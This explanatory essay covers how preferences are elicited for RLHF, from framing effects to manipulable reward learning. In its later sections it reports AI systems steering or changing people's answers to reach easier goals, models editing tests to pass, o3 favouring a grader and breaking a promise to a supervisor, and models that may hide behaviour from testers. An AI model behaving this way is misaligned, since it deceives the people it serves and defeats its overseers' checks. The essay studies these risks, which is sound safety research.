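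Real data sets rarely contain so many repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that in January 2024 Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. People might also remember their first answer and repeat it, in which case the second answer would add no information.

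## When asking the question changes the answer

Every method for repairing inconsistent answers assumes that the resident had a preference before the town asked. If the question helps create the preference, the town is measuring something it partly made. The stability premise rules this out by assuming that how someone asks makes no difference. In practice, the wording of a question can shape the answer, an AI system can choose questions that produce a convenient answer, and a system trained on people's answers can learn to seek favorable answers instead of better outcomes.

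### Preferences that people build as they answer

Suppose the resident has never compared a clinic with a car park. When the town asks, they remember a long wait at the doctor's or a long search for a parking space, weigh what comes to mind, and reply. Psychologists call a preference formed this way a constructed preference. The reply is sincere and may be well informed, but a different question might have brought other things to mind.

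Some of the best evidence comes from pairs of bets like this one:

- A 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- A 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average, the first bet pays $3.95 and the second $3.94. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 261 male undergraduates choose between the bets in each pair and later price each bet separately. People who had chosen the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one. In the largest of the three experiments, 127 of the 173 participants priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. No single utility function fits both their choices and their prices, because the two rank the bets in opposite orders.

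Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversal to how people approach the two tasks. People setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, so the price depends mostly on the size of the prize. They have no such starting point when they choose between bets.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding, but in 1979 they reported that they had replicated it. When participants received a flat fee, they put a higher price on the riskier bet in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safer one. When they played the bets for real money, they did so in 70% of cases. The opposite reversal was much rarer, which is hard to explain by random mistakes.

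Designers could respond by trusting choices and ignoring prices, but a method based on choices can easily turn into one based on prices. The town found the park's utility of 0.7 by offering the resident a series of choices between a guaranteed park and a gamble on the clinic. If it had instead asked the resident what chance of a clinic would be as good as a guaranteed park, it might have got a different number, with no obvious way to tell which was right.

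Choices also change with the wording. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes to fight an imaginary disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these 152 students, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of these 155 students chose the first.

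A fuller description of the outcomes could make the common choices in the Allais paradox consistent, but here both groups had the same options with the same outcomes. Some students may have taken "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, since the sentence leaves out the other 400. The town could avoid that misunderstanding by always stating how many people each plan would help and how many it would not, but it would still have to put one of the two numbers first.

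### Answers with no preference behind them

Some answers may not express even a constructed preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues make this argument in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to have answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Before developers decide how to combine the answers used in RLHF, Ghafouri and colleagues argue, they should find out whether those answers are preferences at all. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

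- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference and answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference depends on what the person happens to consider at the time.
- A measurement artefact results from a misread question or a badly designed task.
- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

To find answers that depend on how a question was asked, developers can repeat it in a later session, reword it, swap the order of the options, and ask related questions that involve the same value. If a resident still says that a park would be better than housing after all four checks, the town has good reason to treat this as a real preference. The checks can't detect consistent misunderstandings. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass all four, so developers also need to ask people how they interpret the words.

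Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to two existing data sets. In one, they found 44 cases in which a person gave identical chatbot exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In the other data set, people scored how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning, their scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

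These results are weaker evidence about comparisons, which don't require a steady scale. The 44 cases include only large disagreements, so they don't show what share of all scores are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than the other.

Removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. More consistent people gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so inconsistency did not just add noise that would cancel out. But someone who gives every request a score of 100 is also perfectly consistent, which may explain part of the difference. Whether removing inconsistent people produces better reward models is still an open question.

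When a person chooses A in 75% of contexts, the Bradley–Terry model gives a utility gap of about 1.1, whatever the reason for the variation. A defender of the model could say that the person has a weak preference for A, which is worth learning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the variation comes from different legitimate considerations, but they object to treating the choices the same way when the person has no preference or when the answer follows the order of the options.

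### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

Designers usually change the model when it doesn't fit the way people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change the answers instead. Participants learned a game in which a van loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal, then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers wanted some participants to judge a route by the points it scored, and others to judge it by its regret, which is how far it fell short of the best possible play.

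They tried three interventions. The first displayed each route's points or regret beside it. The second taught people to work out that number themselves. Some of them then judged routes in a different game, about a spaceship. The third changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows how many answers matched the intended rule.

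| Intervention | Rule | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Points | 49% | 75% |
| Display the number | Regret | 56% | 76% |
| Teach the rule | Points | 54% | 76% |
| Teach the rule | Regret | 69% | 75% |
| Teach the rule, then change game | Points | 60% | 86% |
| Teach the rule, then change game | Regret | 73% | 73% |
| Change the question | Points | 55% | 65% |
| Change the question | Regret | 70% | 69% |

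Six words about immediate outcomes therefore moved the answers by about ten percentage points. The first intervention had around 40 people in each group, but the others had only nine or ten, each giving up to 50 answers. A few unusual participants could have strongly affected the results of the smaller experiments.

In most cases, reward functions learned from the influenced answers led to near-optimal play more often. The main exception was teaching people to count points in the original game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the routes they showed people, which lacked the comparisons a points-based model needs to identify the reward.

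The researchers say that they change how people use their goals to answer, not the goals themselves. This distinction is clear in the game, because everybody had learned how many points a coin was worth and the researchers could check the learned reward against the true one. The resident has no such point values. If the town tells them to think about immediate outcomes, they will think more about the car park that could open next month and less about the clinic that would take three years. If their preference depends on what they consider, the instruction has changed the preference.

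Asking people whether they accept the rule is one way to tell clarification from pressure. On a seven-point scale, people who had learned to judge by regret rated their agreement with that rule at 6.3 on average, while those who had learned to count points rated theirs at 4.2, even though they followed it just as often. Training can therefore make people's answers fit a model they only half agree with, and the better fit would then be misleading evidence about what they want.

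### A system with a reason to steer the answer

Those researchers had no stake in which route people preferred. An AI system that acts while it is still learning its goal may find some goals much easier to achieve than others, which gives it a reason to prefer one answer. Armstrong (2015) calls the resulting manipulation "motivated value selection" in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. A system could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, word the question ambiguously, or start with a hypothetical case that leads people towards a particular principle. In extreme cases it could bribe or threaten them.

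In Armstrong's example, taken from a comedy sketch, an agent gives even odds to two views of what is good, baking cakes or causing deaths. It can produce either one cake or three deaths, and it can ask its programmer which view is right before it acts. If it can't predict the reply, asking gives an expected score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Causing three deaths without asking gives 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent asks.

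Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it still counts as undecided and can score 1.5 by causing three deaths. So it avoids asking a question whose answer it already knows. If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, it would have had an incentive to ask.

Armstrong proposes a condition called conservation of expected ethics, which removes this incentive. Whatever the agent does, its expected future confidence in a view must equal its present confidence. The programmer's reply can still move the agent's confidence from 50% to 0% or 100%, provided the agent considers the two replies equally likely. An agent that knows the reply will be "cake" must already value cake, so it gains nothing by not asking.

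An agent that meets this condition may still avoid information. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other but doesn't yet know which is easier, and it expects the programmer to say that the good one is harder. The statement favours neither cake nor death on average, so it satisfies the condition. But hearing it would lower the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the agent would avoid it. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, including which of the two is easier, but admits that this may be too strict to be useful and that it isn't clear how to build such an agent.

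### Two questions in two orders

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define the property more generally. If π is the system's policy, h is a complete record of what it does and observes, and E(R | h) is the average reward function it would adopt after that record, then a learning process is unriggable when

Σ P(h | π) × E(R | h)

is the same for every policy π, from any point in the process onwards. In other words, no choice of questions can shift the expected verdict.

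Suppose the town's system plans to ask the resident two questions:

- Thinking about days when you are ill, would a clinic or a car park be better for this plot?
- Thinking about days when you are late for work, would a clinic or a car park be better for this plot?

The resident has no settled preference between the two and likes to be consistent, so they repeat their first answer when they hear the second question. If the question about illness comes first, they have an 80% chance of saying "clinic" both times. If the question about work comes first, the chance is 30%. The expected verdict therefore depends on the order of the questions, which makes the process riggable. The town would not notice this from the answers, because the two answers always agree.

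Suppose also that car parks are easy to build. The system will score 10 if the resident wants a car park and gets one, but only 4 if the resident wants a clinic and gets one.

| First question | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Illness | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 |
| Work | 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2 |

The system does better by asking about work first. It would even give up 2 points on either goal to do so, for example by delaying the project until the resident had a bad week for parking. It would then score 8 for a car park or 2 for a clinic, but its expected score would still rise from 5.2 to 6.2. Armstrong and colleagues show that a riggable process can reward a system for doing worse on every goal it is considering.

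The town could toss a coin to decide the order. If the system can't influence the coin or the resident in any other way, the chance of "clinic" is 55% whatever the system does, and the process is unriggable. But the coin still decides many of the verdicts, and nothing about the resident makes 55% the right figure.

Some unriggable processes also allow manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it gets one if its opponent wins. Whether or not it swaps, it is equally likely to end up with a reward for a white victory or a reward for a black one, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still swap, because losing a chess game deliberately is much easier than winning one.

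A stricter property, which the same paper calls uninfluenceable, rules this out. The goal must depend only on facts about the world that the agent can't change, so that asking questions just reveals those facts. *Reward function learning* (2018) illustrates the difference with a robot that can ask an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash, and adopts the first answer it hears. The adult and the infant are equally likely to say "cook", so the process is unriggable, but the robot's choice of whom to ask can still determine what it does. The process would be uninfluenceable if only the adult's answer counted, but also if only the infant's did, or if the robot did the opposite of what the adult wants. The property therefore keeps the system from choosing its own goal without ensuring that the goal is good.

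Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the system pursue the goal it would have learned by following a separate policy that the designers fixed in advance. For the plot, the system would follow the verdict the resident would have given to a questioner with no interest in the result. Someone still has to write that questioner's script and decide whether illness or work comes first.

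A commenter on *Reward function learning* explains why this problem persists. When a system asks people about their preferences, it learns about them, they learn about themselves, and they form new preferences. The commenter thinks that these effects can't be cleanly separated, and that no clear line divides manipulating people from helping them work out what they want. Another commenter suggests preventing the part of the system that learns values from predicting how its questions will affect people, so that it can't plan to manipulate them. However, if training rewarded the system whenever a particular order of questions led to an easy goal, it could learn to use that order without predicting anything.

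### When preferences really change

Some influence lasts. Suppose the resident currently values the clinic at 8 and the car park at 3. The system could build the clinic. Alternatively, it could show the resident advertisements for driving for a year, until they valued the clinic at 2 and the car park at 10, and then build the car park.

The clinic plan wins by 8 to 3 under the resident's present preferences. If the system instead judges each plan by the preferences the resident will have at the end of it, advertising wins by 10 to 8. The resident would also favour advertising in a follow-up survey, because they would be sincerely delighted with the car park.

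Using present preferences rules out the advertising, but it also rules out changes the resident might welcome. Someone who has never lived near a park may come to love one after a summer of using it. The system could instead use the preferences the resident would develop without its influence, but local shops, neighbours and car manufacturers would then shape those preferences. Pettigrew's method of averaging over past and future selves does not solve the problem either, because the system can influence which future self is given weight.

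In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues model a person whose reward function can change over time, partly in response to what the AI system does. They show that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing people in ways they wouldn't want. They also compare eight definitions of what it would mean to serve someone whose preferences change, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. A designer therefore has to choose which version of the resident counts, and can't use the resident's answers to decide, because each version would answer differently.

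### Systems that aim at the answer

A system may learn the wrong goal even if the resident's answers never change. One system might aim to give the resident the better plot, and another to make the resident say the plot is better. As long as the resident judges correctly, the two systems behave identically and receive the same rewards.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the second tendency reward-seeking. They use "grader" to mean whatever process scores a model's output. In one test they describe, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

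Prompts like this are an unreliable test, because a capable model may recognise the trap and give the answer it expects the testers to want. The researchers instead changed what the model believed, in three steps:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks, in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
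3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each copy used each style.

Each copy will tend to follow what its documents say about users if the model serves users, or to follow the grader if the model seeks reward. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so a copy can't simply imitate them. Some versions of the test replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or with an invented European law.

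The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports checks on models whose aims the researchers already knew. The researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The test identified the right party for all three on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For one of these, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

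Højmark and colleagues then examined four stages of one o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, increased during training. Its choices between the other parties changed much less, so it wasn't just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish its task. One copy learned from its documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

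| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late-stage rate of 87% was close to the rate before the model had seen any of the documents, so most of the gap came from the copy that learned that the grader rewarded honesty. That copy looks much more trustworthy, but it kept its promises largely because of what it had learned about the grader. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports.

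This is strong evidence about one training run, on mostly short tasks. The grader in the documents was an automatic program that scored code, so the evidence is less direct for systems trained on people's comparisons. But those systems have the same incentive, because a reward model trained on comparisons is also a grader. More comparisons wouldn't remove the incentive where people judge correctly, because a system that aims at their approval gets as much reward there as one that aims at the better outcome. Changing a model's beliefs can reveal which of the two it aims at, but Højmark and colleagues are unsure how long this will work, because more capable models may notice that the beliefs were planted and hide how they would otherwise behave.
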